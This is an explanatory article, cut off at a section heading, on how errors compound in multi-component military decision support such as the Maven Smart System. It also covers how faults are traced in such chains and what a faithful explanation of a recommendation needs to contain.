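# Trustworthy and explainable AI in military decision support built from several components

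## How military decision support is put together

A decision support system is software that gathers information and offers assessments or options to a person who decides. Armed forces use such systems to keep a shared map of who is where, sort intelligence, plan supply and choose targets. A simple system does one job, such as plotting radar returns for an officer to read. Larger systems join many components. A component is any part that takes an input and produces an output another part uses, such as a sensor, a database, a model, a fixed rule or a person typing in an entry. An intermediate output is passed from one component to the next, and the recommendation is the final output given to the person who decides.

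Combining several components makes these systems useful, but it also makes their advice hard to question. An officer who reads "inspect this ship first" sees only the final recommendation. Several programs produced it from a photograph, a radio signal and an old database entry, and most of those programs worked from the output of others. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 brought public attention to the question of how anyone can trace such advice back to the original data.

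### One ship, stage by stage

Suppose a naval headquarters has one patrol aircraft in the air and two unidentified ships on its map, Ship A and Ship B. The duty officer must decide which ship the aircraft should inspect first.

Military decision support begins with collecting data. A satellite photographs Ship A. A receiver on the coast picks up pulses from the ship's own radar, and a coastal radar reports the ship's position every minute. The ship also broadcasts an identity number, which may be false, and a database lists that number as a cargo vessel's.

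The next steps are detection, which finds that there is something in the photograph, and classification, which names it. A classifier is a program that learns from examples people have labelled to sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes. It usually gives every class a score, and the scores add up to 1. Here the image classifier gives Ship A 0.80 for military and 0.20 for civilian. A second classifier, which works on radio emissions, gives 0.70 for a military type of radar, though this score is about the radar and not yet about the ship. Because the list is fixed, even a kind of vessel that was missing from the training examples gets scores that add up to 1.

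Tracking joins single position reports into a track, an estimate of where one object is and how it moves. For each radar report, the tracker predicts Ship A's position, looks for a detection close to that point, assigns it to the ship and corrects the estimate. When two ships pass close together, the tracker can swap them and from then on attach each ship's history to the other.

Data fusion means combining information from several sources into one estimate or judgement. The fusion step in this example combines the two classifier outputs, the database record and the track into a single probability that Ship A is military. It must first establish that all four concern the same ship. If the photograph shows a different vessel three kilometres away, the result can be worthless even when the arithmetic is correct.

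After fusion, the assessment step works out what the ship's presence means. A full system might relate the ship to an undersea cable or to a convoy due the next day. The small chain here just applies a fixed rule that only military ships are worth checking.

The ranking model then orders the options. In this example, it scores each ship by dividing the probability that the ship is military by the minutes the aircraft needs to reach it. Ship B has a probability of 0.40 and is 20 minutes away, so it scores 0.40 / 20 = 0.020. Ship A is 40 minutes away, so it beats Ship B only if the fusion step gives it a probability above 0.80. The officer sees "Ship B first" if that probability is 0.79 and "Ship A first" if it is 0.81. A small change in the output of an early step can therefore reverse the recommendation, while a larger change, from 0.50 to 0.75, leaves the order the same.

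Finally, a language model writes the summary. A language model is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, so it can answer questions and draft prose on almost any subject. Unlike a classifier, it has no fixed list of outputs. It turns the ranked list, the fused probability and the database record into a paragraph, leaving out some of the information. The officer reads the paragraph and accepts the advice, rejects it or asks for more.

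| Component | Takes in | Puts out | Passes it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Satellite photograph | 0.80 military, 0.20 civilian | Fusion step |
| Emission classifier | Pulses of the ship's radar | 0.70 military type of radar | Fusion step |
| Database record | Earlier entries by people or software | "Cargo vessel" | Fusion step, language model |
| Position track | Coastal radar reports | Position, course, speed | Fusion step, ranking model |
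| Fusion step | The four outputs above | Probability that the ship is military | Ranking model, language model |
| Ranking model | Fused probabilities, flight times | Ordered list of ships | Language model |
| Language model | Ordered list, fused probability, record | Written summary with the recommendation | Duty officer |

The components form a branching network, so "chain" is only a loose description. The track goes to the fusion step, which uses it as evidence of behaviour, such as whether the ship keeps to the shipping lane, and to the ranking model, which uses it for distance. The record also goes to more than one component. One of its paths bypasses the fusion step and leads straight to the language model, so the summary can call Ship A a cargo vessel in one sentence and probably military in the next. The fusion step combines four inputs, and the language model later combines three.

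The chain also contains loops. The aircraft's new photographs go to the image classifier, and the officer's conclusions go into the database. If the officer enters "probably military" based only on the recommendation, without an inspection, next week's fusion step will use the chain's own output as if it were an outside record.

Engineers have an older map of this territory. In the 1980s the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US Defense Department body usually shortened to JDL, began to sort fusion work into levels. With a later addition at the bottom they are:

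- Level 0, signals: is there anything in these pixels or pulses?
- Level 1, objects: where is the ship, and what is it?
- Level 2, situations: how does it relate to other ships, places and events?
- Level 3, impact: what could follow from that, and how bad would it be?
- Level 4, process refinement: what should the sensors look at next?

Some researchers add a level 5 for the user, covering what people see and how they steer the system. The levels need not be carried out in numerical order. Both classifiers, the track and the fusion step belong mainly to level 1, while the advice about the patrol aircraft belongs to level 4 because it directs a sensor. The example includes almost nothing from levels 2 and 3, and staff in a real headquarters would want to know what those levels could add.

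### Advice and autonomous weapons

US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A decision support system only makes recommendations, so if the operator does nothing, the recommended action is not carried out.

The same image classifier can be part of either kind of system, so the difference lies in how people have connected the parts and what authority they have kept. That difference can be small on screen. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main system of this kind, a user can pick a target that software has detected, choose an aircraft from a ranked list and order the strike in one interface. Palantir, the company that builds it, says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters story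 in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The vendor's statement covers who holds the authority, but not how much that person knows when approving a target. A system can formally leave the decision to a human while giving them very little information on which to base it.

### The Maven Smart System

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS and the fullest public description, distinguishes two things that people often call "Maven". Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to military users, and it includes models that recognise targets in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the software platform on which people see and use the results, together with data from many other sources. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped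 in soon afterwards.

The programme began because there were too few people to watch drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that analysts used to spend sixteen-hour days watching it. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) added that good vision models did not solve the problem by themselves, because analysts were still switching between eight disconnected screens. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that 97 percent of the time went on getting the data together and 3 percent on analysing it. By his account, much of the platform's contribution is bringing that data together.

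The Reuters story lists the system's inputs as satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports. CSIS adds intercepted signals and documents. The most precise count, 179 distinct data sources, comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and applies to one headquarters in 2024, Central Command, which covers the Middle East. Industry sources told CSIS that the figure has grown significantly since. Stanley testified that his teams had connected new sources of signals intelligence during the war with Iran and had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. A complete list of inputs may therefore be out of date within days.

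What the system shows the user depends on the stage of the workflow. Computer-vision models find objects in satellite or drone imagery, and the screen marks each possible target with a yellow box. A person reviews the label. For a target the user selects, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After the strike, the same sensors show its effects. These stages, including the feedback, follow nearly the same order as in the ship example, but the system ranks weapons instead of ships to look at. CSIS drew this sequence from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which show how officials mean the system to work but are weaker evidence of how a tired team uses it at night.

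Language models came later, through a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. Palantir has also described a set-up in which another company's software detects objects, the Maven Smart System takes in the detections, and a language-model assistant answers questions about them and suggests next steps. The BBC's sources described a similar system in use. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report on the BBC's findings, analysts reviewed satellite and drone imagery in Maven, and the data then went to Claude and other language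 models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. If that is right, language models worked in the middle of the chain as well as writing up the results at the end.

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport, were using Maven by March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). NATO also uses it, and Poland plans to buy it (Defence24, *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

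Estimates of the number of Maven users vary. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley had told Congress in May that Maven had "over 50 thousand users" and that the number of users had increased four-fold. A four-fold increase from Mazol's January figure would give 200,000, so the two officials cannot have been counting the same thing from the same date. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. About 100,000 users by autumn 2026 is a reasonable estimate, but it relies on officials' statements, and there is no public definition of a user.

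Officials and the vendor are much more willing to give figures for speed and volume. Stanley credits the system with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that an Army corps using the system in exercises, with about 20 people, matched the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. None of these figures is an error rate. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence it presents covers only speed and staffing, so it cannot support the claim about rigor and judgment.

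### Status and model suppliers in late 2026

In a letter of March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. In the letter, which Reuters reviewed, he also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, to Stanley's office and gave future contracting to the Army. On September 22, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as an instruction, not as completed. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on Palantir's 2024 contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion in May 2025.

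The choice of language model has been much less settled. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude without restriction, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". But a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, cites several people familiar with the matter who said the Pentagon was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran, until the week before it announced that it had stopped. Sources in the same report also place Claude inside Maven. Both accounts could be true if the later use of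 Claude was in systems other than Maven, but no public information confirms this.

"The Department of War has ceased the use of Anthropic products," a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, which appeared after a federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25. The main source on what replaced Claude is the vendor, Palantir. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview in October that the department now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and on open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. (Developers of open-weight models publish the models' internal parameters, so customers can run them on their own machines.) Vincent has partial confirmation from Michael, who mentioned Maven users working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and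 xAI's Grok.

Within one year, during a war, the Pentagon replaced the model that reads the detections and drafts the page for the commander, but kept the screen around it in service. Michael said users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster", but he did not say which of the models was right more often.

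## Trustworthiness of the parts and of the whole

When Emil Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked ChatGPT "a lot better", he was describing trust. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. A system is trustworthy if it does what its users need under stated conditions and there is evidence that it does. An officer may trust an untrustworthy system because its summaries read well, or distrust a trustworthy one after a single memorable mistake.

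The duty officer in the ship example needs the aircraft to reach the right ship in time, so perfect labels that arrive two hours late do not meet the need. The stated conditions might be daylight, this stretch of coast and the usual mix of cargo and naval traffic. Every system fails somewhere, so nobody can check the claim that a system works without such conditions. If a system works well but nobody has tested it, the officer cannot tell it from one that works badly, so it does not yet meet the definition of trustworthy.

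Accuracy and reliability are narrower than trustworthiness. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct on some set of cases. If 95 of 100 ships in an area are civilian, a program that always outputs "civilian" is 95% accurate but useless to someone looking for warships. Reliability is consistency over time and repeated use. A classifier can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it labels the same fishing boat military every morning.

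### Why tested parts do not make a tested whole

Much of the available evidence is about single components. Raz, Blasch and Chang (2024), in *A Systems Engineering Perspective on AI Test and Evaluation*, observe that developers of neural networks have concentrated on the algorithms and often neglected how these fit with the rest of a system. It is then tempting to argue that each component passed its test, so the system is trustworthy. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

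1. Every component passed its test.
2. In use, each component will meet the kind of inputs it met in its test.
3. Connecting the components does not change how well any of them performs.
4. If every component performs as it did in its test, the recommendation will be right often enough.

Usually people state only the first. The fourth sounds the safest of the others, and simple arithmetic is enough to put it in doubt. Suppose a chain has five components, each right in 95% of cases, and a wrong output from any one of them spoils the recommendation. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one component makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all five are right is

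0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774, or 77.4%.

Nearly one recommendation in four is wrong, although every component passed with 95%.

The independence of component failures is itself an assumption. Suppose a system chains five components, each wrong on five of 100 cases, and an error in any component makes the system wrong. If no two components fail on the same case, the system is wrong on 25 cases and right 75% of the time. If all five fail on the same five cases, it is right 95% of the time. Testing the components separately cannot narrow this range, because it doesn't show which failures coincide. With ten such components, the lower limit falls to 50%. For a chain of five to be right at least 95% of the time however the failures overlap, each component has to be right 99% of the time.

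These figures are too pessimistic where a later component repairs an earlier error. This is possible when the later component has information the earlier one lacked, such as a radar track that does not fit the photograph. Some errors also have no effect because they are too small to change the order of the list. But a component that corrects errors can also introduce them. Suppose an image classifier is right 95% of the time, and a later check fixes 60% of the wrong labels but makes 1% of the correct ones wrong. The share of correct labels is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9705, or about 97%. If the check makes 4% of the correct labels wrong instead, the share is 94.2%, which is lower than without the check. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so even a good check must leave nearly all the correct labels unchanged to improve accuracy.

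The premise about inputs fails because of how developers usually test. According to Raz and colleagues, developers train a neural network on roughly 80% of a dataset and validate it on the remaining 20%. Both portions come from one collection, so a kind of object missing from the training data is probably missing from the test data as well. The article borrows an example from Barclay Brown's book *Engineering Intelligent Systems*. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of military vehicles, which tend to be green, may well label a green school bus as military, and the test will not reveal this error if it contains no green buses.

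There are real cases as well as the hypothetical bus. Vasankari (2026) reports in *War Machine Learning* that, in a study of sonar images, a vision model failed because the sensor data were poor. Maven's early record looks worse. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept on the news site Bot Mutiny, cites Katrina Manson's book as putting the detection accuracy of Maven's first-generation models below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. The summary does not define detection accuracy, so the figures could reflect missed objects, false alarms or both.

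Unfamiliar inputs can also come from other components in the chain. If the tracker swaps two ships, for example, the language model receives a neat list with the wrong ship at the top and writes a clear paragraph about it. The model would still pass a test that checks only whether the paragraph matches the list.

Shared training data undermine the argument in another way, because two classifiers that learned from the same photographs tend to fail on the same ships. In the five-component chain above, such overlap raises the score towards 95%, but it also makes one component a less reliable check on another. Suppose two classifiers sort ships into military and civilian, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together in 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. If they share a blind spot, that can rise to 5%, or one in 20, so their agreement is much weaker evidence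 than it seems. The same is true of two components that draw on a single source, a problem known as double counting. Shared errors also tend to be concentrated in one kind of case. If the five failures in every hundred all involve wooden cargo boats, a system with a score of 95% may misclassify every wooden cargo boat.

The remaining premise, that connecting components does not affect their performance, conflicts with a basic idea in systems engineering. Raz and colleagues describe the behaviour of a complex system as emerging from interactions among its components and with their environment. Suppose the old image classifier gives a score of 0.80 to a group of ships of which only 60% are military. An engineer finds that recommendations improve if the fusion step subtracts 0.20 from this score, and keeps the correction. A year later the supplier delivers a better classifier that gives the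 same ships the correct score of 0.60. The fusion step still subtracts 0.20 and works with 0.40. The new classifier does better than the old one on every component test, but the whole chain performs worse. The Pentagon made this general type of change when it replaced the language model inside Maven. A higher score for the new model would not by itself establish that commanders now receive better pages.

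The last failure comes from loops, and it affects even the test results. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 ships and gets 50 wrong. Busy reviewers correct 10 of these and accept the other 40, and all 1,000 reviewed labels go into a database. If somebody later tests the classifier against that database, it will match the 950 labels it got right and the 40 errors the reviewers accepted, so it will score 99% even though its true accuracy is still 95%. If developers also train the next version on those labels, it will learn from the 40 errors too.

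### Finding the component at fault

The most direct way to find the cause of a wrong recommendation is to correct one intermediate output, keep everything else the same, and rerun the rest of the chain. If the recommendation is then right, correcting that output made the difference.

Suppose the system advised "Ship B first", and Ship A later turned out to be the warship. The ranking model again divides the probability that a ship is military by the flight time in minutes, and Ship B scores 0.020. The fused probabilities in this table are invented, but the scores are calculated from them.

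| Output replaced | Fused probability for Ship A | Minutes to Ship A | Ship A's score | First on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 40 | 0.0175 | Ship B |
| Image classifier, 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.78 | 40 | 0.0195 | Ship B |
| Emission classifier, 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.77 | 40 | 0.0193 | Ship B |
| Both classifiers | 0.84 | 40 | 0.0210 | Ship A |
| Database record, "cargo vessel" to "naval vessel" | 0.86 | 40 | 0.0215 | Ship A |
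| Position track, 7 minutes closer | 0.70 | 33 | 0.0212 | Ship A |

Correcting either the database record or the track repairs the advice, so neither fault alone was enough to keep the wrong ship on top. Calling one of them "the component at fault" is then a matter of convention. The classifiers present the opposite difficulty. Correcting only one changes nothing, but correcting both also puts Ship A first. An investigator who tries one replacement at a time would therefore clear both classifiers.

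The method also requires stored intermediate outputs, knowledge of what the correct output would have been, and a chain that can be run again under the same conditions. A classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same scores for the same photograph, but a language model can write a different paragraph each time, so it must be run several times. For real events that cannot be repeated, Raz and colleagues describe a version that uses two copies of a statistical model with the same circumstances. The analyst sets one variable, such as the action taken, to a different value in one copy and compares the predicted outcomes.

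*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), by Besmira Nushi and colleagues, is an early study of replacement in a working system. The system captioned photographs using three parts in sequence. The first picked out words for what the image contained, the second built candidate sentences and the third chose among them. The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one part at a time, ran the later parts on the corrected version and had people judge the captions. Corrections often helped, but some made the caption worse because the later parts did not handle the corrected input well. The technology is old, but the fusion step that keeps subtracting 0.20 has the same problem.

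### Language models as fault-finders

Replacement takes time and expert knowledge, so researchers have asked whether a language model can find the fault by reading the log. Most of this work concerns multi-agent systems, in which several language models, each with its own role and tools, exchange messages until they produce an answer. These systems resemble the military chain in that each agent works from the others' output.

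The field's usual definition of a decisive error comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistake is decisive if correcting that one step turns the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. In the ship example, the errors in the record and in the track both qualify, so the earlier one counts as the cause of the failure. The definition assumes that the steps after the correction go right, which a real rerun does not guarantee.

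The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on research questions that need web pages and files. Three experts read the logs and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. This took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and on a first reading the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The labels rest on expert judgement and were not tested by rerunning the systems.

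Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, search the logs for the error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The following averages cover both kinds of system in the dataset, and runs with and without the correct answer to the question given to GPT-4o.

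| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the agent was right about half the time, while the best method for finding the step beat guessing by less than three percentage points. Finding the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one log, and picking any of its steps counts as correct. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

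On the shorter logs, reading step by step found the decisive step 25.5% of the time when the right answer was provided and 15.3% when it was not. A headquarters may not learn the truth about a ship or a building until weeks later, if ever. The methods also did better across many cases than on single ones, and all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system. That would help an engineer decide which component to improve first, but it would be little use to an investigator trying to explain one bad strike.

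Newer models have done somewhat better, though on different and longer tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 named the exact failing step in 21.9% of runs and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. Two large open-weight models named the exact step in 17.9% and 19.1% of runs. These models often get close to the fault, but people still have to search the steps around the one the model names.

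Another approach shows the model which agents used whose output. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the step where the failure becomes visible and trace back to the steps that fed it. A language model then works forward along those links, marking where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. From the remaining candidates, at most four, the model judges which repair would have prevented the failure. On the two parts of Who&When, Liao and colleagues report gains of 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points over the previous best results in identifying the exact step. The approach suits a military chain, where a faulty sentence in the summary may only reveal an old database error. The last stage is still a prediction, because the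 method does not rerun the system with the repair.

Other researchers plant the faults themselves, so the correct attribution is much more certain. *POIROT* (2026) inserts single faults into a multi-agent system for financial trading. Depending on the model and method, 34 to 68 of 102 attributions were correct. Who&When Pro is a much larger collection, with 12,326 failures. It reverses component replacement by substituting a bad output for a good one. *ReCast* (2026) describes the procedure, which inserts one error into each successful run and keeps only the runs that then fail.

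However, planted faults can be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies cues in Who&When Pro that can lead a model to the error without any real checking. In another collection, which mixes planted and natural failures, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time ties with GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier does better on planted errors but worse on natural ones, so the ranking depends on the proportion of each. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar problem with the position of errors. A rerun of one published method with a small model came close to the method's reported accuracy, but did not beat a rule based only on where in the log errors tend to occur.

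The assumption that each failure has a single cause also comes partly from how researchers write the labels. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. *CatchBench* (2026) counts 841 errors in TRAIL, a collection of 148 logs that people annotated in full, or nearly six per log. On this evidence, a language model can shortlist the parts that may have caused a failure. Deciding among them still requires correcting an output and rerunning the system. A military chain should be easier to rerun than a conversation among agents because its classifiers and rules are fixed.

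### Testing the whole in use

Component tests leave many questions unanswered, so the evidence for trustworthiness has to include tests of the complete system with its users. Raz and colleagues recommend counterfactual testing, in which testers build unlikely scenarios to find the conditions that expose hidden faults. Examples include a green bus and two ships that cross paths just as the satellite passes.

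If a system handles 100 independent, realistic cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be close to 3%, since a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without a serious error about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 cases without a serious error. For a force that strikes 13,000 targets in 38 days, a 1% error rate would mean serious errors on 130 targets.

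A case from Syria shows what testing a single component can miss. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. According to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published by The Intercept with the civilian harm monitor Airwars, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he lost his right arm and that his two friends were killed. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is correct, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was in it.

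Shabibi focuses mainly on Somalia, where Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn*, the version of the article on Airwars' site. Shabibi makes a simple before-and-after comparison, using Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven's introduction and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures from the full article, and the last two rows here are calculated from them by division.

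| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Deaths expected at the earlier rate per strike | 25 | 60 |

Minimum deaths rose by 54. The last row implies that about 35 of these are associated with the larger number of strikes and about 19 with more deaths per strike. The evidence for the increase in deaths per strike is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. By a rough calculation, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four if the underlying risk had not changed. The rise in the number of strikes is much clearer, and it fits Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets faster. A targeting system could therefore lead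 to more civilian deaths without becoming less accurate, because it makes more strikes possible, and no test of its classifiers would show this.

The comparison cannot establish that Maven caused either change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) reports that in 2017 the Pentagon lowered the threshold for drone strikes, let lower levels of command approve them and reduced the required certainty about civilian casualties. Looser rules could produce both more strikes and more deaths per strike even without AI. The military also used private contractors more in these years. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI,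 so the 153 strikes probably include some that did not involve Maven. The article itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases.

For the same reasons, the data cannot clear Maven of blame. Shabibi more carefully claims that no evidence supports the advocates who credit AI with reducing harm or making targeting more accurate, and the Somalia figures are consistent with that. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon could do this with its own records.

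The death counts are also uncertain. Much of the information on strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. Airwars estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents that the military has confirmed or whose reporting Airwars graded as fair. The study's two minimums total 104 for just four years, so it probably used a wider set of reports, including weaker ones.

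Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny reports no figures from the company's answer and includes no response from the Pentagon. US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, has long given far lower counts of civilian deaths than Airwars. The Intercept (2019) reported that the command first said a strike on April 1, 2018, early in the study's second period, had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, then admitted a year later that a woman and a child were among the dead. The strike took place under the loosened rules, according to The Intercept (2025). By June 2026 the command had confirmed six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimated as many as 170, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*.

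## What an explanation of a recommendation has to contain

Test results and casualty counts show how often a system's advice goes wrong, but not why it made a particular recommendation. Suppose a duty officer asks why the screen puts Ship A first tonight. The reason is that somebody changed Ship A's database record from "cargo vessel" to "naval vessel", which raised the fused probability from 0.70 to 0.86 and the ship's score to 0.0215, just ahead of Ship B's 0.0200.

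### Explanation and related terms

An explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output. This definition follows *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which distinguishes an explanation from the understanding a person gains from it. "0.0215 for Ship A, 0.0200 for Ship B" is an explanation, though it gives little information.

Interpretability is how far a given person can understand and use what the system provides, so the same explanation can be interpretable to one person and not to another. An engineer who knows the ranking formula sees a narrow lead in those two scores, while an officer in the first week of the job may see only two small decimals.

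Transparency is how much the system reveals about its inner workings and training data. If the supplier publishes every parameter of the image classifier, it becomes more transparent, but an officer still cannot tell from millions of numbers why this photograph scored 0.80. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) separates three parts of transparency: whether a person can follow each step mentally, understand each part, or understand how the system learned. The officer can follow the ranking model's steps by doing the division on paper, but nobody can follow the image classifier's steps this way, even if an engineer understands the training method well.

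A recommendation is traceable if someone can follow it back through the intermediate outputs to its sources, which depends on what the headquarters has recorded. If the headquarters has the classifier's parameters but has deleted the photograph, the classifier is transparent but the recommendation is untraceable. A recommendation can be traceable even when every model is secret, provided a log links the 0.86 to a photograph, a radio signal and a database entry. If that log runs to several thousand lines, somebody still has to turn it into an explanation the officer can read.

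Justification means good reasons for accepting the advice, whether or not the system used them. If Ship A has turned towards an undersea cable, that justifies inspecting it but does not explain its ranking, because the formula does not include cables. If instead the officer traces the ranking to a clerk's typing error in the database, the officer understands exactly why Ship A came first, but the recommendation is still unjustified, even if every model can be inspected.

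Other writers divide the contents of an explanation differently. For example, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a system for the Brazilian armed forces that must justify each recommendation and make the justification traceable to the data sources it consulted. These requirements are separate, since a system could justify a recommendation without identifying its sources, or list its sources without explaining how they support the recommendation.

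### Convincing and false

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two.

Suppose the summary reads, "Ship A is first because the image shows a military vessel and its radar is of a military type." Both reasons match the classifier outputs, and the officer will probably find them convincing. But if the record changes back to "cargo vessel" while the image and radar stay the same, the fused probability falls to 0.70 and Ship B moves to the top. The stated reasons still hold but the order has changed, so the explanation left out the record entry that put Ship A ahead. The explanation is unfaithful even if Ship A turns out to be a warship and the advice was right.

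This comparison is a version of a test in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025). The tester looks for two situations in which the system behaves differently although the explanation cites only features common to both. Winikoff and colleagues trust explanations more when they come directly from the program that made the decision, or from a log like an aircraft's black box, than when they come from a separate model.

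Asking users whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility, not its faithfulness to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. In their example, a system highlights sensible words when its answer is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

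They also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and the reasons for it, and suggest that plausible but unfaithful reasons may be the worst case. The same seems true at a headquarters, where an officer might check the database after a strange explanation but has no motive to after a convincing one.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, since an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. There is still no agreed measure, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. A supplier's claim that its explanations are faithful means little unless the supplier also names the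 test and the conditions.

### One recommendation, five askers

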